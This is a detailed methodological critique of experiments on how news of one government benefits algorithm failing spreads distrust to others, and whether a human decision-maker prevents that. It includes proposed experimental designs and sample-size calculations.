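Two of the three researchers had used this language before, in research on product recommendations. In *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them*, Longoni and Cian (2020) report that when AI assisted a human recommender instead of replacing one, the pair did as well with consumers as a human alone. An article from Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Cian teaches, describes participants as receptive to AI that "enhances and amplifies human intelligence instead of replacing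 it". The pattern closely resembles that of Study 5, so Study 5 is less likely to have been a fluke. But because the earlier work used similar language, it can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of its description either.

To separate the effect of human oversight from the effect of the names, researchers could repeat Study 5 without the names and their explanations. They could also swap the names, calling the method "artificial intelligence" when a person makes the final decision, or "augmented intelligence" when the algorithm decides alone. If the name "augmented intelligence" lowered the expected-error rating even when the algorithm decided alone, an agency could get some of the benefit of oversight just by using that name.

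### A decision-maker, not a monitor

In Study 5, a person decided what each claimant received. "Human oversight" usually suggests a smaller role, watching over a process that otherwise runs by itself, so *a human decision with computer assistance* would be a more literal name.

Study 5 therefore covers only one arrangement, in which a person makes the final decision in every ordinary case. If a nurse reviews only flagged cases, checks one file in fifty, or looks at a cut only after the recipient appeals, the algorithm still makes most of the decisions. An accurate description of such a system would repeat much of what participants read about the algorithm working alone. People might find the human check reassuring and give a rating somewhere between 4.30 and 5.39, or they might hardly notice it. Study 5 does not show which is more likely.

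But readers could easily mistake a weaker arrangement for the one that the researchers tested. In their advice for policymakers, Longoni and colleagues write that "emphasizing having human oversight on algorithmic decision making" prevents the effect, which an agency could take as covering any of these arrangements. The earlier work on recommendations is similarly ambiguous. The Darden article quotes a suggestion that AI could produce an initial recommendation on which a human "signs off", which could mean weighing the recommendation and sometimes rejecting it, or just clicking a button.

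The kind of decision may also matter. Severity of impairment and ability to work are partly matters of judgment, and people might value a human's final say more on these than on a calculation with one right answer. Longoni and colleagues acknowledge that all the studies in the series used cases where it was clear whether a decision was correct, and that more ambiguous errors remain to be studied.

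### Only the second system had a person in charge

Participants read of no supervisor for Michigan's algorithm, so for the group that read about oversight, Ohio's system visibly differed from the one that had failed. In the other two groups, both states used the same kind of system, an algorithm in one group and a person in the other.

If a reader in Ohio learns that an official also made the final determination in Michigan, and that most of the algorithm's calculations were wrong anyway, Ohio's promise that a person will decide no longer sets it apart. The promise might even remind the reader of Michigan. An agency that promises oversight after a scandal elsewhere therefore needs to know whether the failed system came with the same promise. Study 5 covers only the easier situation, in which it didn't.

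Testing whether people respond to the contrast between the states or just to the presence of a person would take at least four groups, one for each combination of Michigan and Ohio with and without a final human decision. If oversight in Ohio reassured people only when Michigan had lacked it, they would be responding to the contrast. If it reassured them equally in both cases, the presence of a person would be enough, even after news that such a person had failed to prevent errors in Michigan.

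### What the participants were not asked

The expected-error rating in the supervised group applied to an algorithm and a person working together. Participants could have given a low rating because they thought Ohio's algorithm was better than Michigan's, or because they thought it was just as bad and expected the person to fix its mistakes. The researchers didn't ask for a separate rating of the algorithm.

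Longoni and colleagues also didn't measure how participants grouped the supervised system. They had predicted that adding a human would stop people from seeing the system as an outsider, the way they tend to see algorithms. A separate survey checked whether people do see algorithms as outsiders, but it covered only three human and three algorithmic decision-makers, with no combination of the two. Study 5 therefore found what their explanation predicts, but didn't test the explanation directly.

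The researchers also did not ask participants in Study 5 whether they would apply for benefits. They did ask in Studies 6a to 6c, where every algorithm worked alone, and those results allow a rough estimate of what oversight might do. In Study 6a, a difference of 0.55 points in expected error accounted for 0.13 points of extra reluctance to apply. At the same rate, the 1.09-point drop in expected error in Study 5 would reduce reluctance by about 0.26 points on the seven-point scale. The rates in Studies 6b and 6c give reductions of 0.34 and 0.23 points. The total differences in reluctance in the three studies ranged from 0.52 to 1.04 points, so reductions of this size would narrow the gap but not close it.

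The guess depends on the assumption that expecting fewer errors would in itself make people more willing to apply. It also leaves out other possible benefits of a human decision-maker, such as having someone to argue with, so the real benefit could be larger. People might equally rate a supervised system in a distant state more highly but behave no differently when filling in their own forms.

### One study so far

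Study 5 appears to have no published direct replication. The four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* support the gap between the algorithm and the person, but not the finding that oversight removes it. Manoli and colleagues never had participants read about a chatbot and a human working together. The gap appeared throughout the original series, but the evidence that a final human decision removes it comes from a single group of about 100 people on Mechanical Turk.

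## Whether oversight blocks the spread or raises trust in general

Longoni and colleagues conclude from Study 5 that putting a person in an oversight role "eliminated failure transference from one algorithm to another one". This implies that the news from Michigan made people think worse of an algorithm working alone in Ohio, but not of one that assisted a person. Study 5 can't show whether the news changed people's opinions, because all 304 participants read about Michigan's failure before they rated Ohio's method.

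Someone who had never heard of the Michigan scandal might also expect fewer mistakes from a system in which a person has the final say. Oversight would then raise trust in general, and people would rate the supervised system higher whether or not there had been a scandal elsewhere.

### Two routes to the same ratings

The spillover onto a system is its average expected-error rating after people hear that another system failed, minus its average rating without that news (the no-failure baseline). *Blocking* is the number of points of spillover that oversight prevents, calculated as the spillover onto an unsupervised system minus the spillover onto a supervised one.

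After the news in Study 5, the average ratings were about 5.4 for the algorithm alone and 4.3 for the algorithm assisting a person. This table uses two invented sets of baselines, both of which lead to those ratings.

| Invented case | Ohio's system | Without the news | After the news | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | Algorithm alone | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Full blocking | Algorithm assisting a person | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
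| No blocking | Algorithm alone | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| No blocking | Algorithm assisting a person | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

If human oversight fully blocks the spread of distrust, people who haven't heard the bad news about another algorithm rate the supervised system and the algorithm alone as about equally likely to make mistakes. Hearing the news raises that rating by a point for the algorithm alone and doesn't change it for the supervised system. If oversight blocks none of the spread and only raises trust in general, people rate the supervised system as less likely to make mistakes even before they hear the news, and the news raises both ratings equally.

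Other baselines are possible. If the supervised system had started at 3.8, the news would have added half a point to its rating, so oversight would have prevented half the damage. If it had started at 3.0, the news would have added 1.3 points, and oversight would have made the spillover worse. The ratings might also have been 5.4 and 4.3 from the beginning, in which case the news changed nothing. That is less likely, since Manoli and colleagues, who did include a neutral story for comparison, found that one AI's misconduct lowers opinions of others.

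As before, let A stand for the average rating of the algorithm alone, with 1 for ratings after the news and 0 for ratings without it. Let S stand for the average rating of the supervised algorithm. Then

Blocking = (A₁ − A₀) − (S₁ − S₀) = (A₁ − S₁) − (A₀ − S₀)

Study 5 found that A₁ − S₁ was 1.09 points, but it did not measure A₀ − S₀, the advantage a supervised system has when nobody has heard of a failure. Subtracting that advantage from 1.09 gives the amount of blocking. If the advantage were half a point, blocking would be about 0.6 points, give or take about 0.4 for the chance variation in Study 5.

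If oversight blocks the spread of distrust, promising it would help an agency in Ohio only a little in ordinary times but a lot after a scandal in another state. If oversight only raises trust in general, the promise would help equally at all times, but the scandal would still lower trust in the agency by a full point.

### The shared error rate

Longoni and colleagues' best reply is that every participant read an average error rate of 35 to 40% before the Michigan story. If this information had worked perfectly, participants in every group would have started out expecting the same number of mistakes from Ohio, whatever method it used. There would then have been no head start, and all 1.09 points would have come from oversight blocking the spread of distrust.

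One figure is unlikely to have that much effect. It describes states' current calculations, but Ohio was about to adopt a new method, and participants may have expected an algorithm and a person working together to beat the average.

The rest of the series allows a rough check. If participants did start with different expectations of algorithms and people, and the shared error rate evened them out, the gap between the second algorithm and the second person should be smaller in the studies that gave the rate. The gap was 0.67, 0.89 and 0.79 points in those three studies, within the range of 0.46 to 1.00 found in seven studies without the rate. Perhaps starting expectations never mattered much, which would support Longoni and colleagues, or the error rate didn't change them. The stories and samples differed too much to tell. Even the more favourable explanation covers only algorithms and people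 working separately, not an algorithm that assists a person.

### Trust in supervised systems when nothing has gone wrong

Other researchers have described supervised and unsupervised systems without mentioning a failure, and their results give some idea of the head start. Their figures can't be subtracted directly from the 1.09 points because they used different scales. But the larger the head start, the less of the 1.09 points blocking could explain.

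Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents repeatedly chose between two options whose features varied at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters on average across variations in the others.

All respondents compared five pairs of algorithm-assisted systems for issuing work visas, then five pairs for issuing residents' parking permits. For half the respondents, the parking permits depended on where applicants lived, which left officials little discretion. For the other half, they depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. In each system, the algorithm made 100, 75, 50 or 25% of the decision, and officials made the rest.

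The table gives some of the estimates, in percentage points. A figure of +4 means the change made people 4 points more likely to choose the system.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Officials make 50% instead of none | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Officials make 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
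| The algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

All nine estimates for human involvement are positive but small. Horvath and colleagues mark only one as significant at the 5% level, the 4-point estimate for visa decisions in which officials do 75% of the deciding. Human involvement had even less effect on how fair respondents thought the systems were. Accuracy and the right to appeal mattered far more. In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Horvath said that people are willing to give up heavy human supervision if the technology works.

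Among respondents who would rather deal with an official than use an app, support for a visa system rose from 47% when the algorithm made the whole decision to 54% when officials made most of it. Keen app users showed no such preference for decisions by officials.

The wording may have made the effect of human involvement look smaller than it is. Respondents read that "an administrator processes the application" even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so every system included an official. It is also hard to picture what an official does when making 75% of a decision. Careless answers may have weakened the estimates too, since only 479 respondents passed all three attention checks. But carelessness would also have weakened the estimates for accuracy, which were still large.

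Horvath and colleagues also tested an effect similar to blocking. They predicted that human involvement would make people more tolerant of a system's bad features, such as low accuracy or a high price. If so, high accuracy should give an algorithm less of an advantage when officials make more of the decision. For visas, the advantage of 99% accuracy over 80% was about 2 points smaller when officials made 75% of the decision than when they made none of it, a difference well within the range of chance. For parking permits, the advantage stayed the same in one version and grew by 4 points in the other, an increase that was also not significant.

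Across all the features, Horvath and colleagues estimated 66 such combinations and found one significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three. In the significant combination, people minded a £100 charge for a parking permit less when officials with little discretion made most of the decision.

These respondents judged a system by its own accuracy, shown as a figure in a table, and read nothing about a different system leaving people in debt. Putting a person in charge might persuade people that Ohio's system is unlike Michigan's without making them more forgiving of Ohio's own mistakes. The results therefore don't rule out that oversight blocks the spread of distrust, but they give no reason to assume that it protects a system from bad news in general.

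The head start looks much larger in a study that described a person making the decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals, a scenario adapted from a system Amsterdam had proposed. In one version, the AI judged whether a property was an illegal rental, and its verdict triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other, the AI screened the properties, and a civil servant weighed its output and decided whether to send the letter.

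Participants judged the AI alone very differently from the AI with a civil servant deciding, even though none of them had read about a failure. Whether a civil servant decided accounted for about 32% of the variation in how capable participants thought the decision-maker was. Fairness ratings were 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. Participants saw neither arrangement as benevolent, but on a scale from −3 to 3 they gave the AI alone an average of −1.68 and the AI with the civil servant −0.49, a difference of about *d* = 0.9. In Study 5, the difference between the algorithm alone and the algorithm assisting a person was *d* = .81.

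Of these ratings, capability is the closest to what Study 5 measured, since a more capable decision-maker should make fewer mistakes. If people think a supervised system is more capable before they hear any bad news, they probably also expect it to make fewer mistakes. Part of the 1.09 points would then have been there before the bad news, though we can't tell from capability ratings how much.

Oversight seems to have less effect when a person supervises the algorithm instead of making the decisions. Yurrita and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of this arrangement. In one, the person supervised every decision, and in the other, only those in which the AI had low confidence. Neither study found that people thought the supervised system was significantly fairer than full automation. Yurrita and colleagues describe the research on combining people and algorithms as inconclusive, and most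 earlier work compared algorithms only with people working without them.

German evidence also favours leaving decisions to people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants consistently saw fully automated decisions as illegitimate, but thought better of AI when it supported human decision-makers. Labels can also reassure people without mentioning a person. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that certification labels increase the adoption of AI by raising trust.

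In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 participants used a system instead of reading about one. They renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a self-service kiosk, with the researchers simulating the AI. Each participant dealt with an AI working alone, an AI under human supervision, or a person advised by an AI. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between these arrangements.

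They take this as a sign that standard questionnaires miss something, but the small sample is a simpler explanation. Divided evenly, 43 people make three groups of 14 or 15, and a comparison between two groups that size would miss a difference as large as the one in Study 5 almost half the time. In interviews, the same participants said they valued human involvement, as long as it was meaningful and not symbolic. They wanted to discuss their circumstances before a decision and have a conversation afterwards that would help them appeal.

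When a person makes the final decision, as in Study 5, people probably do trust a supervised system more than an unsupervised one even before they hear of a failure elsewhere. That makes full blocking unlikely, because it requires people to see almost no difference between the systems before the news. Partial blocking is still quite possible, but none of these studies can confirm it, since none combined news of a failure elsewhere with a choice between supervised and unsupervised systems.

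### An experiment that would decide

Six groups of participants would be enough to answer the question. Each group would read one of three stories about Michigan and then rate one of two systems in Ohio.

| News from Michigan | Ohio's algorithm works alone | Ohio's algorithm assists a person |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | A₀ | S₀ |
| An algorithm working alone failed | A₁ | S₁ |
| An algorithm assisting a person failed | A₂ | S₂ |

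Study 5 included only the two groups in the middle row and a group that read about people. Adding the groups in the top row would supply the missing baselines, so blocking could be calculated directly as (A₁ − A₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

The bottom row would show whether Ohio's promise still works when Michigan had made the same one. If moving from the middle row to the bottom row raises the rating of Ohio's supervised system more than that of its unsupervised one, the promise has become less effective. Comparing only S₂ with S₁ would not show this, because people may find a failure more alarming in general if a person failed to catch it, which would make A₂ higher than A₁ as well.

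The story without a failure should be as long as the others and describe Michigan's benefits without mentioning how well the state calculates them, since praise could improve people's opinion of Ohio. The researchers would also have to drop the sentence about 35 to 40% of calculations being inaccurate, because it is bad news in itself and could raise the baselines they need to measure. They should also leave out the names "artificial intelligence" and "augmented intelligence".

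The seven-point scale could understate the blocking. Someone who already rates the unsupervised system at 6 or 7 has little room to go higher after bad news, so the measured spillover onto that system would be too small. As a check, researchers could ask participants how many claims out of 100 they expect Ohio to get wrong.

An experiment of this kind needs larger groups than Study 5 had, because blocking is measured as a difference between two differences, and chance variation in all four averages affects it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n people, each average has a variance of σ²/n. The four variances add up to 4σ²/n, so the standard error of the blocking estimate is 2σ/√n.

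Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting blocking of size δ at the 5% significance level. Then δ has to be about 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving for n gives

n = 4 × 2.80² × σ² / δ²

The standard deviations in Study 5 ranged from 1.31 to 1.37, so 1.35 is a reasonable value for σ. Detecting half a point of blocking would then take 4 × 7.85 × 1.82 / 0.25, or about 229 people per group. That makes 916 people for the four groups in the top two rows and 1,374 for all six.

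A simple comparison of two averages would need about 115 people per group to detect a half-point difference. Detecting the full point of blocking in the invented case would take 58 per group. But with about 100 per group, as in Study 5, researchers could reliably detect blocking only if it was about three-quarters of a point or more, so they could easily miss the effect of oversight that prevents half the damage.

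Asking each participant to rate Ohio's system both before and after the news would require far fewer people. If the two ratings correlated at 0.5, two groups of 115 could measure blocking as precisely as four groups of 229. However, people who have just given a rating may stick to it, or may guess what the researchers are looking for. Separate groups avoid both problems. At the 35 cents that each participant in Study 5 received, paying all 1,374 people would cost only about $481, before the recruitment platform's fees.

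## The explanation that people see algorithms as all alike

Longoni and colleagues think that distrust spreads between algorithms because people see them as a uniform group of outsiders. A human decision-maker stops the spread, on this view, because people no longer see the system as an outsider. The account has five steps:

1. People class algorithms as an out-group, a group to which they themselves don't belong.
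2. The members of an out-group look much alike.
3. When the members of a group look alike, people apply news about one of them to the rest.
4. Putting a person in the loop takes the combination of person and algorithm out of the out-group.
5. News of another algorithm's failure therefore no longer applies to the combination.

The conclusion about oversight depends on all four earlier steps, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

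### Where the idea comes from

*Out-group homogeneity* is the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. A lawyer, for example, might think of accountants as all rather similar while knowing how much lawyers differ. Psychologists have found the tendency in groups based on race, religion, nationality and profession. Brauer and Er rafiy (2011) report that more than 200 studies have examined how varied people think groups are.

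Park and Rothbart proposed in 1982 that people judge an out-group mainly from their beliefs about the group as a whole (summarised in Brauer, 2001). A simpler possibility is that people meet fewer members of other groups and so see less of the variety within them.

According to Rubin in *People often get confused between members of the same social group*, whether a group looks uniform also depends on how much its members really vary, how large and powerful it is, and which trait people are judging. The impression can be partly accurate. When Guinote and colleagues (2002) had high-power and low-power groups interact, the results suggested that members of the high-power groups really differed more from one another.

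People could think that benefit algorithms are alike for reasons unrelated to "us" and "them". An agency can make exact copies of software but not of an official. A reader who assumes that most states buy much the same program will see their algorithms as uniform, however she feels about machines.

### Outsiders, or just not people

To check that people see algorithms as an out-group, Longoni and colleagues surveyed 300 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants read short descriptions of three people and three algorithms doing government work, such as calculating unemployment benefits. They rated how much each belonged to their own group, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average was 1.86 for the algorithms and 5.34 for the people.

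The gap is very large, but taken literally, the question has an obvious answer, because an algorithm isn't a person and can't belong to any group of people. An object such as a filing cabinet would presumably have scored about as low, so the low score doesn't show that people see algorithms as a rival group. Participants probably took "group" to mean human beings, since they gave officials a high score even though few participants can have worked for the federal government.

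Longoni and colleagues use social identity theory as their framework. It is the stronger claim that people define themselves partly by their groups, and that the division between "us" and "them" affects how they treat others. The survey would have been more informative if it had also asked about a pocket calculator and people from a group that participants clearly saw as different from their own.

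Some behavioural evidence does suggest that people treat machines as "them". In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019), 945 people in Japan and the United States played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants thought they were playing against a person or a machine, but a computer script always made the opponent's moves. The opponent had a virtual face typical of one of the two countries.

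When the opponent's face came from the other country, participants cooperated about 41% of the time with supposed people and 34% with supposed machines. When the face came from their own country, the difference was not significant. The gap also disappeared when a foreign-looking opponent showed joy after both players cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant. De Melo and colleagues conclude that people see machines as outsiders by default, but that signs of shared culture or friendly intent can override this.

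That is closer to the evidence required to support the theory, although people may simply feel less guilty about betraying a machine. The researchers analysed the same-country and different-country pairs separately, so they did not directly test whether a shared culture made the gap smaller. People could also cooperate less with a machine without thinking that all machines are alike.

### How similarity relates to expected errors

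In Study 2, Longoni and colleagues tested whether perceived similarity could explain why distrust spreads further among algorithms than among people. The 502 participants read that an algorithm or a person had got most of Michigan's unemployment benefit calculations wrong, then rated how likely Arkansas's algorithm or official was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the official.

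Participants then thought about the algorithms, or the officials, doing such work across the country. They rated their agreement with three statements, including that these "most likely resemble one another in terms of their characteristics and capabilities". On a scale from 1 to 7, perceived similarity averaged 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for officials, a large difference (*d* = .96). The average for officials was still above the midpoint of 4, so participants saw them as fairly similar too.

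If people see algorithms as alike because algorithms are an out-group, then the people who feel most distant from algorithms should also see them as most alike. Nobody has shown this, and Study 2 and the survey about group membership used different participants.

There is separate evidence that a group's variety affects how people judge its members. In *Stereotypes and Social Judgment*, Lambert showed participants how 50 men or women had scored on a test of physical skill and varied the spread of the scores. The spread affected how participants then judged new members of the group. This is unsurprising, since people also generalize about things they don't see as an out-group. If one copper wire conducts electricity, they expect the next one to as well.

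To link similarity to expected errors, Longoni and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which splits a difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third measure and a part that doesn't. The calculation has two steps. Participants rated algorithms 1.14 points more similar to each other than people. Among participants who had read about the same kind of decision-maker, each extra point of perceived similarity went with about 0.42 extra points of expected error, a figure that follows from the published results. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

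1.14 × 0.42 ≈ 0.48

In this analysis, similarity accounts for about 72% of the 0.67-point gap in expected error. The remaining 0.19 points were not statistically significant.

### What mediation analysis leaves open

The participants who read about an algorithm were chosen at random, so the story must have caused the difference in perceived similarity. But perceived similarity itself was not assigned at random, so the 0.42 is only an association between two opinions and could have arisen in several ways.

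Seeing algorithms as alike may have led people to expect more errors in Arkansas, as this explanation requires. But participants appear to have answered the questions about similarity after rating Arkansas, and some may have justified a harsh rating by agreeing that algorithms are all the same. Others may have tended to choose high answers on every scale. A participant who thinks governments all buy the same cheap software would also give high answers to both questions.

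Mediation analysis can show that the data fit a proposed chain of causes, but it can't show which way the chain runs. The data here would also fit the reverse chain, in which expecting errors makes people see algorithms as alike. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives an indirect effect in that direction of about 0.27 of the 1.14-point difference in similarity, well above what chance would produce.

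A study can test only the explanations that its researchers think to measure. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied a similar spillover between unrelated algorithms and explained it by "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly people's belief in what they and an AI can achieve together. This explanation and the one from Longoni and colleagues could both be partly right, but neither study measured the other's explanation.

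Study 2 tested two rival explanations. One was that people generalise because they know little about AI. Participants answered 16 multiple-choice questions about AI and algorithms, and averaged 9.9 correct answers. Their scores made no significant difference to the gaps in expected errors or perceived similarity. If anything, people who knew more saw slightly more similarity (*p* = .053). This counts against general ignorance as the cause, though people who understand AI may still not know who supplies Arkansas with software.

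The other rival explanation was that people blame a human's mistake on passing circumstances, such as a bad day, and an algorithm's mistake on something built in that other algorithms might share. Participants did see more internal causes behind the algorithm's work, but this explained none of the gap in expected errors (an indirect effect of −.01). However, the questions were about why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, such as for its own sake or for an external reason, and not about why the calculations went wrong. An official might do the job for the salary and still make mistakes because of a bad day, so the test provides little evidence about how people explain failures.

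### Telling people that algorithms differ

Study 3 deals with the main weakness of Study 2 by randomly assigning who would be led to see the group as varied. Longoni and colleagues had 403 participants read much the same Michigan story. Some also read that states use different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms "share very few similarities" and would be hard to put in one group. The story about people also came in two versions, one that stressed variety and one that didn't.

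| Description of the group | Arkansas's algorithm | Arkansas's official | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of variety | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| Variety stressed | 4.64 | 4.45 | 0.19 |

Stressing variety lowered the algorithm's expected-error rating by 0.64 points (*p* = .001) and hardly changed the official's. (One sentence in the article describes the algorithm's rating as higher, but the averages show that it was lower.) The gap between the two ratings shrank by 0.70 points (approximate 95% interval 0.15 to 1.25). The remaining gap of 0.19 was not significant, but its interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.56, so an appreciable difference could have remained.

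In a separate check with 200 people, the one-sentence text about contractors lowered the perceived similarity of the algorithms from 5.34 to 2.63. This 2.71-point drop in similarity went with a 0.64-point drop in expected error, or about 0.24 points for each point of similarity, compared with 0.42 in Study 2. At the lower rate, the difference in similarity found in Study 2 would explain about 0.27 of the 0.67-point gap, or 40% instead of 72%.

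This comparison is rough because it combines results from different people and assumes that each point of similarity matters equally. If the text had already removed all the spillover, making the algorithms seem even more varied could not lower the rating further. Still, the comparison suggests that the association in Study 2 may exaggerate how much similarity matters.

The official's steady rating also doesn't clearly show that participants already saw people as varied, which is how Longoni and colleagues interpret it. Officials had scored 4.46 for similarity in Study 2, which left plenty of room for the text to make them seem more varied, and the separate check covered only algorithms. The text may not have changed how participants saw officials, or there may have been little spillover between officials to remove.

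### A direct reason not to generalise

Participants in Study 3 read that algorithms doing this work in different states came from different contractors and were unlikely to resemble one another in their "characteristics and capabilities". Besides making algorithms seem like a varied group, this gave anyone who believed it a good reason not to judge Arkansas's algorithm by Michigan's, whether or not they had previously thought of algorithms as a uniform out-group.

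Study 3 is therefore good evidence that people generalise less when they think two systems are unrelated, but much weaker evidence that they generalised in the first place because they saw algorithms as outsiders.

Researchers could separate these two possibilities by telling participants that benefit algorithms vary widely across the country, but that Michigan and Arkansas use the same contractor. The expected-error rating should still fall if the general impression of the group matters most, but stay high if people mainly care whether these two systems are related.

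People can also carry an opinion over without thinking about a group. In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but for every 10 points higher participants estimated it at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

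Only one AI was involved, so some carry-over makes sense, and participants could not have been generalising from one member of a group to another. They seem to have used the most closely related information they had as a first guess. A reader who knows only that Michigan's algorithm failed might do the same when judging Arkansas's.

### Whether Study 3 rules out algorithm aversion

Longoni and colleagues argue that if people simply disliked algorithms, they would rate Arkansas's algorithm worse than its official even after reading that algorithms vary. The gap nearly disappeared among people who had read this, so the researchers conclude that the results don't support algorithm aversion as an explanation. They make the same argument against the idea that people hold algorithms to higher standards and so react more strongly when one fails.

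A dislike that stays the same whatever people read would add as much to the gap in the second row of the table as in the first, so it can't explain why the gap shrank. At most it could account for the remaining gap, which, based on the data, is somewhere between zero and about half a point.

But dislike of a group can change. Brauer and Er-rafiy found that making a human group seem more varied reduced prejudice and discrimination against it. If the same holds for algorithms, the text about contractors could have weakened generalised algorithm aversion itself. A person who objects to algorithms in general may object less after reading that they have very little in common.

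The text might also have made Arkansas's system sound better, because it mentioned contractors who train algorithms "for these purposes", which suggests specialist work. Like Study 5, this study lacked a no-failure baseline. If people who had read nothing about Michigan also rated Arkansas's algorithm 0.64 points better after reading about the contractors, the text would be reassuring people in general rather than stopping distrust from spreading.

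The explanation that people hold algorithms to high standards also remains possible in a modified form. People may be especially shocked when an algorithm fails, yet not hold the failure against another algorithm that they have just learned is unrelated. Study 3 rules out explanations in which similarity makes no difference, but it does not show that similarity is the only thing that matters.

Manoli and colleagues also use similarity to explain why one human's misconduct damaged opinions of other assistants in their first study but not opinions of humans in general in their second. They call this explanation speculative and say they did not test it. An explanation based on similarity can easily fit opposite findings when nobody measures similarity.

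### What a person in the loop is supposed to change

The link between this explanation and human oversight has the least support. Longoni and colleagues assumed it in Study 5 without measuring how participants categorized Ohio's supervised system, so the result is also consistent with any other reason for trusting a person with the final decision.

Adding human oversight may not change which group people put the system in. Ohio's algorithm still makes the initial calculation, so a participant could still see it as just another algorithm, even with an official overseeing it. A disabled claimant may not see the official as one of "us" either. The survey's participants rated people highly, but they were judging officials in the abstract, not an official who had just cut their hours.

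The closest support comes from research on robots. In an experiment reported in *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020), 81 students competed at guessing prices in teams of two people and two robots. After each round, a member of the winning team decided how loud a blast of noise each player would hear. Participants treated the robots on their own team better than the humans on the other team. People can evidently see machines as part of their group when they work together.

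Those students were on the team themselves, though, and had met their robots, some of which greeted them in English. A benefit claimant only reads that an official is working with a program, and will never meet the official or see the program. Neither Fraune nor de Melo and colleagues tested whether changing a machine's group stops people from blaming it for another machine's failure.

### What the account predicts

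If the account is right about oversight, people should see supervised systems as more varied than algorithms working alone, or as more like themselves. Longoni and colleagues' existing questions would be enough to test this. Supervised systems should score lower than unsupervised ones on similarity, or higher on group membership. If the two score the same on both measures, and people still expect fewer errors from supervised systems, the account is wrong about oversight, even if it is right about why distrust spreads.

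The oversight label should also add little once people know that algorithms vary. If they no longer judge Ohio's algorithm by Michigan's failure, there is no spillover for human oversight to prevent. An experiment could test this with four groups who all read about Michigan's failure. One group would also read the text about contractors, one would read that a person makes the final decision, one would read both, and one would read neither.

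Suppose the rating is 5.39, as in Study 5, with neither the text about contractors nor a human decision-maker. Based on the earlier results, the text alone would lower it by 0.64 points to 4.75, and a human decision-maker alone would lower it by 1.09 points to 4.30. If both work only by stopping people from generalising, combining them should lower the rating to about 4.30. If their effects are separate and add up, it should fall to about 3.66. Given the spread of ratings in Study 5, a study would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two outcomes.

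The existing results weakly suggest that a human decision-maker does more than remove the spillover. If both interventions only removed the spillover, neither should lower the rating by more than the spillover itself, yet the drop in Study 5 was 0.45 points larger than the drop in Study 3. That difference could be due to chance, and the two studies described different benefits. But we would expect such a difference if people also trust a human decision-maker for reasons unrelated to how alike algorithms seem.

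## Other explanations: correction, learning, control and responsibility

People might expect fewer mistakes from a supervised algorithm without having any view on how alike algorithms are. They may think that the person supervising it will catch its errors, learn from failures in a way software does not, listen to what they say, or have to answer for the result. Longoni and colleagues tested other alternative explanations in Studies 2 and 3, but not these four, and the results of Study 5 are consistent with all four.

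### A person who catches mistakes

The supervised algorithm in Study 5 made only "an initial calculation". That sounds like a draft, and people tend to assume that whoever receives a draft will correct it.

An invented example shows how that assumption would affect the spread of distrust. Suppose people expect an algorithm working alone to get 30 claims in 100 wrong, and the news from Michigan raises this to 50. Suppose they also expect a reviewer to correct a share *c* of the algorithm's errors and add none. If they expect the algorithm to make *a* errors in 100 claims, they will expect *a*(1 − *c*) errors to remain after review.

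| Ohio's reviewer | Errors expected without the news | Errors expected after the news | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Catches half the errors | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Rushed, and catches one in ten | 27 | 45 | 18 |
| Cannot change the figure | 30 | 50 | 20 |

If a reviewer catches half the errors, people expect 15 fewer errors from Ohio before they hear about Michigan, and the spillover is also halved. So if people expect correction, oversight both raises trust in general and blocks part of the spread. It could block the whole spread only if people expected the reviewer to catch every mistake, and then they would expect no wrong decisions from Ohio. Participants in Study 5 were far less optimistic. On average they still leaned slightly towards expecting wrong calculations from the supervised system, so if correction is the whole explanation, some distrust still spread.

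The evidence for the correction explanation is indirect. Yurrita and colleagues' participants thought a civil servant who weighed an AI's output was much more capable than the AI alone, which would make sense if they expected the civil servant to catch the AI's mistakes. Correction would also explain why the supervised algorithm in Study 5 scored slightly better than a person working without an algorithm, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

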